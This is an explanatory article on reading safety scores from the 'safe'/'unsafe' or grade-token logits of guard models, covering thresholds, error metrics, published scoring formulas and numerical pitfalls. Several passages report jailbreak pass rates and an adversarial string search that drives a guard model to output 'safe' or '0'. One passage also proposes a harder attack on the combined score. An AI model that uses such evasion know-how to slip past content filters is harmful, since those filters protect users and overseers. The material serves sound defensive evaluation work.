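# Reading a Safety Score from the Answer-Token Logits of a Classifier Model

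## What does a language-model safety classifier output?

A guard model is a language model that judges whether a message, or a reply to it, breaks a safety policy. Companies that run chatbots use guard models to filter what users send and, in a separate check, what the chatbot is about to send back. Developers build them by training an existing language model on labelled examples, or by prompting one with the policy and asking for a verdict. A guard model usually outputs a text label such as "safe" or "unsafe", which other software has to find in the output and turn into a decision to block or allow.

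Before a language model writes each word, it computes a number for every word it could write next. An operator with access to these numbers can subtract the one for "safe" from the one for "unsafe" and use the difference as a score. The operator can then choose how high the score must be before the filter blocks anything, which isn't possible with only a "safe" or "unsafe" label.

### One message through a guard model

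*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced Meta's guard model of the same name with an example. A user asks, "How do you buy a tiger in America?" and the chatbot answers, "Go to the zoo, steal one." The correct verdict is "safe" for the question and "unsafe" for the answer, with criminal planning as the violated category.

The software first assembles a prompt from four parts: the task (check the user's messages, or check the chatbot's), the policy as a numbered list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and instructions on how to format the verdict. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the template for a later version, Llama Guard 4, whose layout is nearly the same. Its default policy has fourteen categories, from violent crimes to abuse of code interpreters. The software must leave out the chatbot's answer when the guard model checks the question about the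 tiger, but it keeps the question as context when the model checks the answer. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) writes the two tasks as p(Y | X) and p(Y | X, R), where X is the user's message, R the reply and Y the label.

An operator can edit the policy without retraining the model because the policy is in the prompt. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard to support such edits. For some training examples, they removed every category that the example violated from the policy and changed the correct label to "safe". So "unsafe" from Llama Guard is supposed to mean "breaks a rule on this list", which is narrower than "dangerous".

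A tokenizer then splits the prompt into tokens. A token may be a short word, a fragment of a longer one or a punctuation mark, and each comes from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of items. The model runs the whole prompt through its layers once (a forward pass) and produces a number, called a logit, for each item in the vocabulary. The logit rates how well that item would continue the text. It can be positive or negative and is meaningful only relative to the other logits, since adding the same amount to all of them would not change the model's predictions.

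The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of item i, then

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Exponentials make every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers and a vocabulary of only four items, that the classifier assesses the chatbot's answer about the zoo and gives "unsafe" a logit of 9, "safe" 7, "Safe" with a capital 2, and "The" 1. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 88.0% for "unsafe", 11.9% for "safe", and about 0.1% for the other two together. The software then chooses a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, here "unsafe". Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it would produce "unsafe" in about 88 of 100 runs and "safe" in most of the rest.

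The software appends the chosen token to the prompt and runs the model again for the next one, until the verdict is complete. Llama Guard writes "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, after "unsafe", a second line with the codes of the violated categories. A parser then reads this text. *DecipherGuard* (2025) counts a prompt as unsafe if the first line Llama Guard generates contains the token "unsafe".

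### What the text verdict leaves out

Suppose a second message gives "unsafe" a logit of 8.1 and "safe" a logit of 7.9, with the other two logits unchanged. The probabilities are now about 55% and 45%. Greedy decoding still produces "unsafe" and the parser reads the same verdict, so later steps can't distinguish the two messages. The verdict records only which answer token had the higher logit. The difference is in the logit margin, the "unsafe" logit minus the "safe" logit, which is 2 for the first message and 0.2 for the second.

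With sampling, the second message would get the less likely verdict in almost half of all runs, even though the logits are the same every time. Someone could estimate the 55% by running the model a few hundred times and counting the verdicts, but the first pass already produced that number.

*SelfGrader* (2026) proposes a jailbreak detector built on logits, which it says "preserve distributional information before decoding". Much software discards this information. For example, according to Mozilla.ai's documentation for its guardrail library, the *llama guard* wrapper returns the generated text and the category codes but leaves its score field empty.

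A score of 88% is a reliable estimate of how often such messages are harmful only if the classifier is calibrated. An uncalibrated score can still do well at ranking harmful messages above harmless ones.

### Thresholds and error rates

The filter flags a message when its score is at or above a chosen value, called the threshold. Here are ten invented messages with invented scores and the labels a careful human reviewer would give them.

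| | Message | Reviewer's label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wants help forging a prescription | harmful | 0.98 |
| B | Threatens a neighbour | harmful | 0.91 |
| C | Asks how to kill a frozen computer process | harmless | 0.74 |
| D | Asks how to get past a shop's alarm at night | harmful | 0.62 |
| E | Quotes a slur in order to report it | harmless | 0.41 |
| F | Wants a working phishing email "for a novel" | harmful | 0.33 |
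| G | Asks how to sharpen a kitchen knife | harmless | 0.12 |
| H | Asks about flu symptoms | harmless | 0.06 |
| I | Wants a train timetable | harmless | 0.03 |
| J | Asks why the sky is blue | harmless | 0.01 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the filter flags A, B, C and D. Recall is the share of harmful items it flags, here three of four, or 75%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items it flags, here one of six, or 17%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here also three of four.

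Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches the phishing request but also flags the message from the person reporting a slur, so recall rises to 100% and the FPR to 33%. At 0.9, the filter flags no harmless messages but misses half of the harmful ones. No threshold classifies all ten messages correctly, because the harmless message C scores higher than the harmful messages D and F, and the harmless message E also scores higher than F.

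The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against FPR at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The table contains 24 pairs of one harmful and one harmless message, and the harmful message scores higher in 21 of them, so the area is 0.875. Random scores would give an area of about 0.5.

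The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. A common estimate of the area under it (AUPRC) averages the precision at each harmful item, going down the list. Here those precisions are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.67, and their average is 0.85.

The two areas respond differently when harm is rare. If the table contained a hundred copies of each harmless message, the ROC curve would not change, and the FPR at a threshold of 0.5 would still be 17%. But the filter would flag 100 harmless messages along with 3 harmful ones, so precision would drop to 3%. Real traffic is closer to this version. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled at OpenAI, and hateful threats in 0.017%. They reported their results as AUPRC, and Inan and colleagues followed their example.

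Neither curve can be drawn without a score, because a set of text verdicts gives only one recall and one FPR, which is a single point. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* model card reports an AUPRC of 0.985 and an FPR of 4.0% for Llama Guard 3 on Meta's own English test set. For GPT-4, which Meta prompted with the same hazard taxonomy, it lists an FPR of 15.2% and "N/A" under AUPRC. Inan and colleagues had no AUPRC for GPT-4 in 2023 either, because they had no probability score from it. Meta's comparison therefore can't show how GPT-4 would have done at a stricter setting, with its FPR also held to 4%.

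A classifier can perform poorly at one threshold because the threshold is badly placed or because its scores don't separate harmful content from the rest. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.95 for OpenAI's moderation system in one comparison, even though the system flagged conservatively at the 0.5 threshold. A lower threshold would probably have helped. On hateful images, the same system caught 4.3% of cases, with an area under the curve of 0.49. Changing the threshold wouldn't fix this, because the scores barely separate hateful images from the rest.

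### Where the method came from

Moderation services returned scores well before anyone used a chat model as a safety classifier. Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, gave comments a toxicity score between 0 and 1. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) describes the model behind it at that time as a convolutional network trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Perspective let users choose the cut-off above which text counts as toxic. *RealToxicityPrompts* uses 0.5, and *Digital Guardians* (2025) cites a recommended range of 0.7 to 0.9 for research. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

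OpenAI's 2022 moderation model started from a GPT model but could no longer generate text. Markov and colleagues replaced the final layer, which produces logits for the vocabulary, with eight small classifier networks ("heads"), each built only to score one category of harm.

The method of reading a score from the logits of ordinary words came from search engines. In *Document Ranking with a Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Model*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2020) used T5, which takes text in and puts text out, to sort documents by relevance. They gave it a query and a document followed by "Relevant:", and trained it to answer "true" or "false". They then applied softmax to the logits of those two tokens only and sorted the documents by the probability of "true". They found this method by trial and error. Sorting by the logit of "true" alone failed almost completely, and so did a softmax over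 the full vocabulary. They also chose answer words that are single tokens, so that each answer has one logit, and noted that the decoding method doesn't affect a score taken from one step's logits. The survey *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) calls the system monoT5.

Nogueira and colleagues suggested that words might work better than a new head because a head starts from random values and has to learn everything from the training examples, whereas the layer that outputs "true" has already learned the word's meaning in pretraining. With 2,000 training examples, monoT5 scored 0.238 on a measure of how high the relevant passage ranks. A BERT model with a fresh classification layer scored 0.127, below plain keyword search at 0.184. When the researchers replaced "true" and "false" with the meaningless fragments "ab" and "de", monoT5's score fell to 0.163. With the full training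 set, the choice of words hardly mattered.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, applied a similar reading to a model's judgement of its own answers. They showed the model a question and an answer it had proposed, asked whether the answer was true, and called the resulting probability P(True). The prompt offered the choices "(A) True" and "(B) False", and they read the probabilities of the lettered options, so the answer token was a letter whose meaning was set by the prompt. Later papers often describe P(True) instead as the probability of the word "True", as *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation* (2024) does.

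Llama Guard applied the idea to safety filtering in December 2023. Inan and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on part of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. They noted that "safe" and "unsafe" are both single tokens in its vocabulary, and that the classifier score "can be read off from the probability of the first token". The model can also score each category separately if it is run once per category, with only that category in the policy, and generates one token each time. On ToxicChat, a benchmark of real conversations between users and a chatbot, Llama Guard reached an AUPRC of 0.626, against 0.588 for OpenAI's moderation service and 0.532 for Perspective. Llama 2 without the extra training wrote only malformed outputs, so Inan and colleagues entered its AUPRC as zero. This is a little harsh, because the untrained model's logits for "safe" and "unsafe"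 could still have been used to rank the messages, well or badly.

Other developers use the same method with different answer tokens. Liu and colleagues list "harmful / unharmful" and "yes / no" among the pairs in use, and *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) uses the single letters U and S. SelfGrader prompts the model for a grade and reads the logits of number tokens.

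A reply to ctdfuji in *How to get the probability score from Llama-Guard* explains that a language model outputs a full set of logits for every position in the text. The score has to come from the logits for the answer token. According to a user's *Tutorial* on Hugging Face, Llama Guard 3 always generates a whitespace token before its answer, so the tutorial's code adds the whitespace to the prompt and reads the logits that follow.

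The same detail weakens an argument by Wang and Li (2025) in *OpenGuardrails*. Their guard model computes its score from the first token and lets operators set the threshold for each request. They contrast this with Qwen3Guard, whose output begins "Safety: Safe", and conclude that Qwen3Guard's fixed text format rules out a continuous threshold. The first token of that output is useless as a score, but Qwen3Guard generates the word after "Safety:" from logits, like any other language model, so anyone who runs the model themselves can look for a score there.

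## How do answer-token logits become a score?

The basic score is the logit margin, m. Developers of guard models have published several formulas that look different. Some express the margin on another scale, while others use different tokens and can rank the same messages differently.

### From two logits to a probability

Softmax gives the token "unsafe" the probability exp(z_unsafe) / Z, where Z is the sum of the exponentials over the whole vocabulary. The logarithm of that probability is z_unsafe − log Z, and the logarithm for "safe" is z_safe − log Z. Both tokens compete for the same place in the text, so Z is the same number in both expressions and subtraction removes it:

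m = z_unsafe − z_safe = log p_unsafe − log p_safe

An operator who has log-probabilities can therefore compute m without the logits. This helps with commercial models, whose APIs may return only the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens. *ShieldGemma* (2024), Google's report on its guard models of that name, includes a score for GPT-4 based on the log-probability of its first token. GPT-4 reached an AUPRC of 0.847 on Google's own test prompts, compared with 0.894 for the best ShieldGemma model. The figure that Meta listed as "N/A" was thus obtainable for at least one version of GPT-4. If "safe" is missing from the list an API returns, the operator knows only that its log-probability is no higher than the lowest one listed, which gives a minimum for m.

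To get a number between 0 and 1, the operator ignores every other token and rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to 1. The harmful token's share is the two-token probability. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by p_unsafe shows that it depends only on m:

p_unsafe / (p_unsafe + p_safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

Suppose "unsafe" has a logit of 14.2 and "safe" has 12.9. The margin is 1.3, so the two-token probability of "unsafe" is 1/(1 + exp(−1.3)) = 1/1.273 ≈ 0.79. Under the model, "unsafe" is exp(1.3) ≈ 3.7 times as probable as "safe".

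A margin of 0.2 gives a ratio of 1.2 and a two-token probability of 0.55, while a margin of 6 gives a ratio of 403 and a probability of 0.998. Greedy decoding outputs "unsafe" in both cases. The text verdict is therefore equivalent to thresholding the margin at zero, unless a third token has a higher logit than both answers.

An operator can set the threshold on either scale. A two-token probability of t corresponds to a margin of log(t / (1 − t)), so flagging at 0.9 is the same as flagging at a margin of 2.2. The two scales rank messages in the same order, so they produce the same ROC and precision-recall curves.

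The probability of "unsafe" over the full vocabulary can rank messages differently from the margin, which is the "unsafe" logit minus the "safe" logit. Suppose the model gives "unsafe" 0.60 and "safe" 0.30 for one message, and "unsafe" 0.55 and "safe" 0.01 for another, with the rest on other words. The full-vocabulary probability ranks the first message higher, but the margin ranks the second higher, at 4.0 compared with 0.7. The failure of Nogueira and colleagues' full-vocabulary softmax was a severe case of this mismatch.

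### Reading the right tokens in the right place

The software has to end the prompt where the model would write its verdict. *ShieldGemma* gives a template that ends by telling the model to start its answer with "Yes" or "No" and then explain itself step by step. The verdict comes first, so one forward pass is enough and the model doesn't have to write the explanation. The prompt also has to include any text that a model always writes before its verdict, such as Llama Guard 3's whitespace token or Qwen3Guard's "Safety:".

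Each token in the vocabulary has a numeric identifier, and the operator needs the identifiers of the two answer tokens. Looking up the word "unsafe" can return the wrong one, because many tokenizers have separate tokens for "unsafe", "Unsafe" and "unsafe" with a space in front, each with its own logit. Which one the model produces depends on the text just before the answer. For example, it may produce the version with the space when the prompt ends in a colon and the version without it when the prompt ends in a line break. The operator can reliably find the right identifiers by having the model generate a few verdicts and printing the identifiers of the tokens it produced.

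Some labels aren't single tokens. A tokenizer might split "unharmful" into "un" and "harmful", in which case the label's probability is the probability of "un" times the probability of "harmful" given "un". If these are 0.4 and 0.9, the label has a probability of 0.36. An operator who reads only "un" gets 0.4, which also includes every other word that begins with "un", even "unsafe", which has the opposite meaning. If a tokenizer splits "harmful" and "harmless" after "harm", both labels have the same first token, so the logits at the first position can't be used to distinguish them. The software then has to add "harm" to the prompt and compare the logits of "ful" and "less".

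With the identifiers in hand, the calculation takes two lines of Python:

```
logits = model(**inputs).logits[0, -1]
m = logits[unsafe_id] - logits[safe_id]
```

The 0 selects the first message in the batch, and the −1 selects the last position, whose logits are for the next token.

The forum thread that ctdfuji started about Llama Guard scores contains several versions of this code, and some are wrong. One applies softmax and then tests whether the result is greater than 0.5. The result is a table of probabilities, one for every vocabulary item at every position, so the test has no single true or false answer, and the program stops with an error instead of returning a wrong score.

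Another version of the code runs without errors and prints the probability of whichever token the model chose. For a chatbot that tells a sad user to get drunk, it prints "unsafe" with 0.9747. For a chatbot that explains how to stop a Linux process, it prints "safe" with 0.9998. Using those two numbers as risk scores would rank the Linux advice as more dangerous. The person who posted the code warned that the numbers wouldn't work with a threshold.

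The code in the thread's last reply is right to look up both answer tokens by identifier, but it swaps two digits in the one for "unsafe". The earlier output shows that token as 39257, and the new code reads 39527. Because 39527 is also a valid identifier, the program prints the probability of an unrelated token. That probability is probably close to zero for every message, so an operator who used the program would conclude that nothing is unsafe.

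Reading the logits at position −1 can also fail when messages are processed in batches, because software pads the shorter messages with filler tokens to match the longest. If the filler is at the end, position −1 holds filler for all but the longest message. The software should put the filler at the start or look up where each message ends.

Libraries can also change the logits before returning them. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the "scores" from text generation are the logits after applying any temperature setting and any filter that removes unlikely tokens. If a filter has removed "safe", that token's score is minus infinity and the margin is infinite. The library has a separate option to return the original logits.

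Most of these mistakes show up if the operator scores a dozen obviously harmful and obviously harmless messages and checks that the sign of m matches the verdict the model writes. The operator can avoid this work by using a ready-made wrapper, such as the *ShieldGemma* wrapper in Mozilla.ai's guardrail library. It reads the logits of "Yes" and "No" at the final position, applies softmax to the pair, and rejects a prompt if the probability of "Yes" is at least 0.5, a threshold the user can change.

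### Formulas in published guard models

*ShieldGemma* defines the probability of a violation as

(exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

where LL is the log-probability of a token. With T = 1 and α = 0, the settings behind Google's reported results, this is exactly the two-token probability.

T is a temperature. With α at zero, the formula becomes 1 / (1 + exp(−m/T)), so T divides the margin m. A margin of 1.3 gives 0.79 at T = 1 and 0.66 at T = 2. Raising T moves every score towards 0.5 but keeps the ranking the same, so T can correct probabilities but can't help separate harmful messages from harmless ones.

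The smoothing term α also pulls scores towards 0.5, most strongly when the model gives little probability to either answer. With α = 0.05, a message with 0.88 on "Yes" and 0.12 on "No" drops from 0.88 to 0.85. A message with 0.022 on "Yes" and 0.003 on "No" has the same ratio, and so the same two-token probability, but drops to 0.58. That seems sensible, since a model that gives most of its probability to other tokens provides little evidence about the policy, but it also means that α can change the ranking of messages. Smoothing works only if the formula uses log-probabilities. With raw logits, exp(14.2) is about 1.5 million, so adding 0.05 has almost no effect.

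A ShieldGemma model checks one policy at a time. To get an overall score, Google's team ran it once per type of harm and took the highest probability. Adding a policy can raise that maximum but never lower it, so a threshold that suits one policy will flag more harmless messages when the operator applies it to the maximum across six policies.

IBM's Granite Guardian models also answer "Yes" or "No". In *Granite Guardian*, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) add up the probabilities of different spellings of each answer. Their software takes the 20 most probable tokens, converts them to lower case, strips the spaces, and sums the probabilities of those that contain "yes" and, separately, those that contain "no". It then takes the logarithm of each sum and applies softmax. The exponential in softmax cancels the logarithm, so the score is the "yes" total divided by the sum of both totals.

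This saves the operator from picking one spelling, but the matching rule is loose. Taken literally, it counts "Now", "Note" and "Another" toward the total for "No" whenever they make the top 20. If no spelling of "No" makes the top 20, its total is zero and the logarithm is undefined, so the code needs a small minimum value. The label can also contradict the score, because Granite Guardian takes its label from the first token it generates. If "No" has probability 0.40, "Yes" 0.35 and "yes" 0.20, greedy decoding outputs "No" even though the probability of risk is 0.58.

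*TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) further trains Llama Guard 3 on 16,267 prompts from Taiwan, where local slang and political vocabulary had caused errors in the original model. It computes the score from only the probability p of the answer token that the model wrote. The score is p if that token is "unsafe" and 1 − p if it is "safe". This method is convenient because the software needs just one log-probability, which many inference servers return along with the text.

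When the two answers share all the probability, 1 − p is the probability of "unsafe" and the formula agrees with the others. Otherwise, the score counts the probability of all other tokens as "unsafe" after a "safe" verdict and as "safe" after an "unsafe" verdict. This can make the ranking contradict the verdicts. If one message gives "unsafe" 0.45 and "safe" 0.44, and another gives "unsafe" 0.30 and "safe" 0.40, the model calls the first unsafe and the second safe, but the first scores 0.45 and the second scores 0.60.

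A well-trained guard model may rarely leave that much probability on other tokens. Chu and colleagues used this formula to measure an AUPRC of 0.970 for TWGuard and 0.654 for Llama Guard 3 on 665 Taiwanese prompts. They scored both models the same way, so the formula is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The table applies the formulas to one invented output, in which "Yes" has a probability of 0.30, "yes" 0.15, "No" 0.40 and "The" 0.15. "Yes" means the message breaks the policy.

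| Formula | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two-token probability; ShieldGemma with T = 1, α = 0 | 0.30 / 0.70 | 0.43 |
| ShieldGemma with T = 1, α = 0.05 | 0.35 / 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Granite Guardian | 0.45 / 0.85 | 0.53 |
| TWGuard | 1 − 0.40 | 0.60 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the message passes under the first two formulas and is flagged under the last two, so an operator who copies a threshold from a paper also needs to copy that paper's formula.

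### Scores from a scale of grades

A guard model can also grade a message on a scale. The software reads the logits of the number tokens and applies softmax to only those logits. It then multiplies each grade by its probability and adds the results to get the expected value. On a scale with only the grades 0 and 1, the expected value equals the two-token probability.

In *Video-SafetyBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used such a scale to judge how harmful the answers of video-reading models were. They asked Qwen2.5-72B, a general language model, to grade the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5, and called the expected value of the grade RJScore.

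Suppose a judge grades an answer from 1 to 5, and the logits for the five grades are 10, 11, 12, 11.5 and 10.5. Softmax gives probabilities of 0.06, 0.16, 0.43, 0.26 and 0.10, and the expected value is 3.18. For a second answer, the logits are 11.5, 11.5, 12, 9 and 7. The probabilities are 0.27, 0.27, 0.44, 0.02 and 0.003, and the expected value is 2.23. The judge would write "3" for both answers. RJScore counts an answer as harmful if its expected value is above 2.85, so it flags the first and passes the second.

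Liu and colleagues chose the threshold of 2.85 using 1,132 answers, each labelled by at least three people. RJScore agreed with the majority label 91.0% of the time, compared with 88.4% for the same model's written judgement. It had a lower false-positive rate (12.3% compared with 18.4%) but missed more harmful answers (5.8% compared with 4.7%). Some of the improvement could come from tuning the threshold to match the human labels, since the written judgement had no such tuning.

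An expected value doesn't show how the model's probability is spread across the grades. A model that puts all its probability on grade 3 gets a score of 3, and so does a model that puts half on grade 1 and half on grade 5. The calculation also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, though nothing in the model's training guarantees that.

*SelfGrader* applies the method to jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training. By default, the chatbot's own model does the grading. The prompt lists types of harm and gives examples with grades, such as 0 for baking a chocolate cake and 9 for blackmailing a colleague. The software asks about each message twice, once for a grade of how malicious it is and once for a grade of how benign it is. It then turns the benign grade around and averages the two. With grades from 0 to 9 the formula is

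score = 0.5 × malice + 0.5 × (9 − benignness)

and the software blocks a message that scores above 4.5, the middle of the scale. Suppose a novelist asks how a character might pick a lock, and the expected grades are 5.5 for malice and 7.5 for benignness. The malice grade alone would block the question. The combined score is 2.75 + 0.75 = 3.5, so it goes through. Before averaging, the software also drops all but the most probable fifth of the grades, because a long tail of unlikely grades would drag the expected value towards the middle.

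The prompts printed in the paper use the grades 0 to 9, but the main experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct used 101 grades. Across six kinds of attack, 2.51% of jailbreak prompts got past SelfGrader, compared with 70.05% for Llama Guard on the same prompts. Many jailbreaks fail even without a filter, so a smaller share, 0.11%, both got past SelfGrader and drew a harmful answer. With no filter, 9.98% drew a harmful answer. SelfGrader blocked 1.91% of harmless prompts on average. It blocked none of the maths and programming questions, but 6.3% of a set of harmless prompts designed to look harmful.

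SelfGrader relies heavily on its example grades. Without them, 70.27% of jailbreaks got through. The examples also determine what the numbers mean. When the researchers added examples that graded medical questions as forbidden, the share of questions SelfGrader blocked in one medical test set rose from 0.42% to 94.31%, with almost no change on ordinary requests.

Asking both questions also seems to help. With only the malice question, the share of harmless prompts blocked rose to 29.26%, and with only the benignness question, 48.47% of jailbreaks passed. But these tests kept the threshold at the middle of the scale. Both the malice and benignness grades may tend to be too high, in which case moving the threshold would recover part of the loss without a second question.

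Fewer jailbreaks passed when the scale had more grades, but the gains shrank: 11.07% passed with two grades, 2.51% with 101, and 2.17% with 1,000. The tokenizer can limit the number of grades. Vicuna-13B has single tokens only for the numbers 0 to 9, so the researchers had to use ten grades, and 18.50% of jailbreaks passed. Vicuna is an older and weaker model, which may explain more of the difference than the scale does. With Qwen2.5-7B, SelfGrader made no errors on about 2,200 jailbreaks and 2,100 harmless prompts. A perfect result on that many prompts is unusual and needs to be repeated independently.

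The researchers also attacked the score by searching for a string of characters that would make the model answer "0". No jailbreak passed the classifier this way, while 47.10% passed Llama Guard when the search aimed for "safe". But "0" means harmless in the first question and extremely dangerous in the second, so a string that produced "0" both times would leave the combined score at 4.5, the middle of the scale. Searching for a string that produced a low grade on the first question and a high grade on the second would be a harder test.

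### Rounding

Converting a margin to a probability loses some information because computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, the numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart. A margin of 20 corresponds to a probability of 0.999999998, which the computer rounds to exactly 1, as it does for every margin above about 17. Messages with margins of 20 and 30 therefore get the same score, and no threshold can separate them.

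The loss affects only the top of the scale. A margin of −20 gives a probability of 0.000000002, which the format stores accurately because it can represent many more numbers near zero than near 1. The TWGuard formula, however, loses detail at both ends, since a "safe" verdict whose probability rounds to 1 gets a score of exactly 0. Log files often lose even more detail. If they print probabilities to four decimal places, the probability for every margin above 9.9 appears as 1.0000.

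Storing the margin avoids these problems. Software can compute the probability from the margin, but it can't recover the margin from a probability that has rounded to 1. Storing both log-probabilities also works, because the less likely token's value is still near −20 or −30 even when the other has rounded to 0.

The logits may already be rounded before the score is computed, because many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that saves memory by keeping only two to three significant digits. Between 8 and 16, bfloat16 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so logits of 14.2 and 12.9 become 14.1875 and 12.875, and the margin is 1.3125 instead of 1.3. Between 16 and 32, they are 0.125 apart. Logits of 20.05 and 20.00 both become 20, so the margin is zero and the written verdict depends on how the software breaks ties.

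If both logits fall in that upper range, every margin is a multiple of 0.125, so only 33 values are possible from −2 to 2. In a set of ten thousand messages, hundreds could have the same margin. Any threshold flags either all of them or none, so the operator may be unable to hit a chosen false-positive rate exactly. Near a margin of zero, a step of 0.125 changes the two-token probability by about three percentage points.

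The software has to do the last calculation in 32 bits, because converting the finished logits to 32 bits doesn't undo the rounding. In most models, each logit is the dot product of the model's final internal state and a list of weights for that token. Two of these per message take very little compute compared with the rest of the forward pass. Small differences will remain, since the earlier layers still run in 16 bits and the hardware may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes.

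## What does the score give that a text verdict does not?

The most basic advantage of a score is that every message gets one, even when the parser can't extract a verdict from the model's text.

WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, answers three questions in one block of text: whether the user's request is harmful, whether the chatbot refused, and whether the chatbot's response is harmful. Software then has to find each "yes" or "no". The WildGuard wrapper in Mozilla.ai's guardrail library fails closed, meaning that it blocks the content and reports a parse failure if it can't find a verdict it needs. It always needs the verdict on the request, and when it is checking a response, it also needs the verdict on the response.

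The library's wrapper for Llama Guard, the model from Inan and colleagues, instead blocks content only if the generated text contains "unsafe", so content passes when that text is empty or garbled. The same kind of formatting error can therefore block a harmless message in one wrapper and let a harmful one through in the other.

The *ShieldGemma* wrapper doesn't parse text, so it needs no rule for an answer that can't be parsed. It reads two logits, which exist whatever the model would have written. It therefore returns a score even when the model would have failed to give a verdict, which can hide the failure. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* lists the probability of the "Yes" or "No" token as the output of the version that checks images.

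According to its documentation, the WildGuard wrapper leaves the score field empty because the model gives yes/no verdicts and no calibrated probability. As with Qwen3Guard, an operator who runs the model can still compute a margin from the answer-token logits. The verdict on the request comes first, so its margin needs one forward pass. The verdict on the response is on the third line, so the software has to supply the first two lines, and the margin may depend on the answers in them.

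### Less noise and less text

If a model assigns probability p to "unsafe" and 1 − p to "safe", two sampled verdicts on the same message disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). That is about 50% at p = 0.55 and 4% at p = 0.98. Using the score avoids this randomness, but so does greedy decoding, so the score has this advantage only over sampled verdicts.

Reading the score instead of generating text saves little computation with Llama Guard, whose "safe" is one or two tokens, but it can save hundreds of forward passes when the model would otherwise write an explanation. The model has to process the prompt either way, and the policy may be the longest part of it. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das (2026) also found that the instructions were much longer than the text being classified. They classified Texas police crash reports with Jev, a model that returns a probability for each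 question and writes no text. Their 27 questions took up about 3,450 tokens of each call, compared with 89 for a typical report.

### Ranking messages and moving the threshold

Suppose a filter flags 300 messages a day and the reviewers have time to read 50. Scores let them start with the messages most likely to be harmful, or with those just above the threshold if they want to find the filter's mistakes. Text verdicts are the same for every flagged message, so the reviewers would have to pick 50 at random.

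The operator can also change the threshold without retraining the model, so one model could serve a homework app for children with a threshold of 0.2 and a forum for security researchers with a threshold of 0.8. An operator who has stored last month's scores can calculate how many of those messages a new threshold would have flagged without running the model again.

Mozilla.ai's test results include a case where an adjustable threshold would be useful. On the harmless prompts in the XSTest test set, WildGuard flagged 1.2% and ShieldGemma 10.8%. On the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, another test set, WildGuard flagged 78.9% and ShieldGemma 13.7%. (The OR-Bench figures are multiples of 1/95, so the test probably used only 95 prompts.) An operator whose traffic resembled OR-Bench could raise ShieldGemma's threshold and measure again. The WildGuard wrapper returns only a verdict, so the operator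 has no threshold to adjust. Even if there were one, raising it would help only if harmful prompts scored higher than the harmless ones WildGuard flags, and the verdicts don't show whether they do.

### Asking the model to write a number

An operator could also get a number by asking the model how confident it is. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) compared this stated confidence with token scores for Qwen's reasoning model QwQ-32B. They asked the model to classify a text as safe or unsafe and to write a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the classification was correct. They calculated the token score from the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe". They ran the test with and without the model's usual reasoning, using the same prompts for both scores.

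The table shows percent recall at a 1% false-positive rate for four of the nine test sets, along with the size-weighted average over all nine.

| Test set | Token score, no reasoning | Stated confidence, no reasoning | Token score, with reasoning | Stated confidence, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AegisSafety | 39.7 | 4.7 | 31.5 | 0.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 23.2 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 29.0 |
| ToxicChat | 46.8 | 25.8 | 25.8 | 28.3 |
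| XSTest | 94.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 42.3 |
| Average of all nine | 30.6 | 10.0 | 16.8 | 15.5 |

When the model did not reason first, the token score did better than stated confidence on all nine sets, and stated confidence had a recall of zero on five of them. When the model did reason first, their averages were almost equal, and stated confidence did better on three sets. The gap narrowed mostly because the token score lost almost half its recall.

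The two scores ranked messages in a similar order. Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree and is 1 when they are identical, averaged 0.86 without reasoning and 0.81 with it. On AegisSafety without reasoning, the correlation was 0.93, even though one score flagged eight times as many harmful messages as the other.

Chegini and colleagues suggest that the confidence values a model writes are too coarse to adjust the threshold finely. Suppose a test has 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful messages, and the model writes "Unsafe" with a confidence of 100 for 15 of the harmless ones and 400 of the harmful ones. At a 1% false positive rate (FPR), the classifier can flag at most 10 harmless messages. Even the highest possible threshold, 100, flags 15, so recall at 1% FPR is zero.

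Token scores for the same 415 messages would probably all differ. A threshold on those scores might let the operator catch 300 of the harmful messages while flagging only ten harmless ones, for a recall of 30%. With stated confidence, the operator could flag a random two-thirds of the tied messages and get a recall of about 27%, but which users the filter blocked would then depend on chance.

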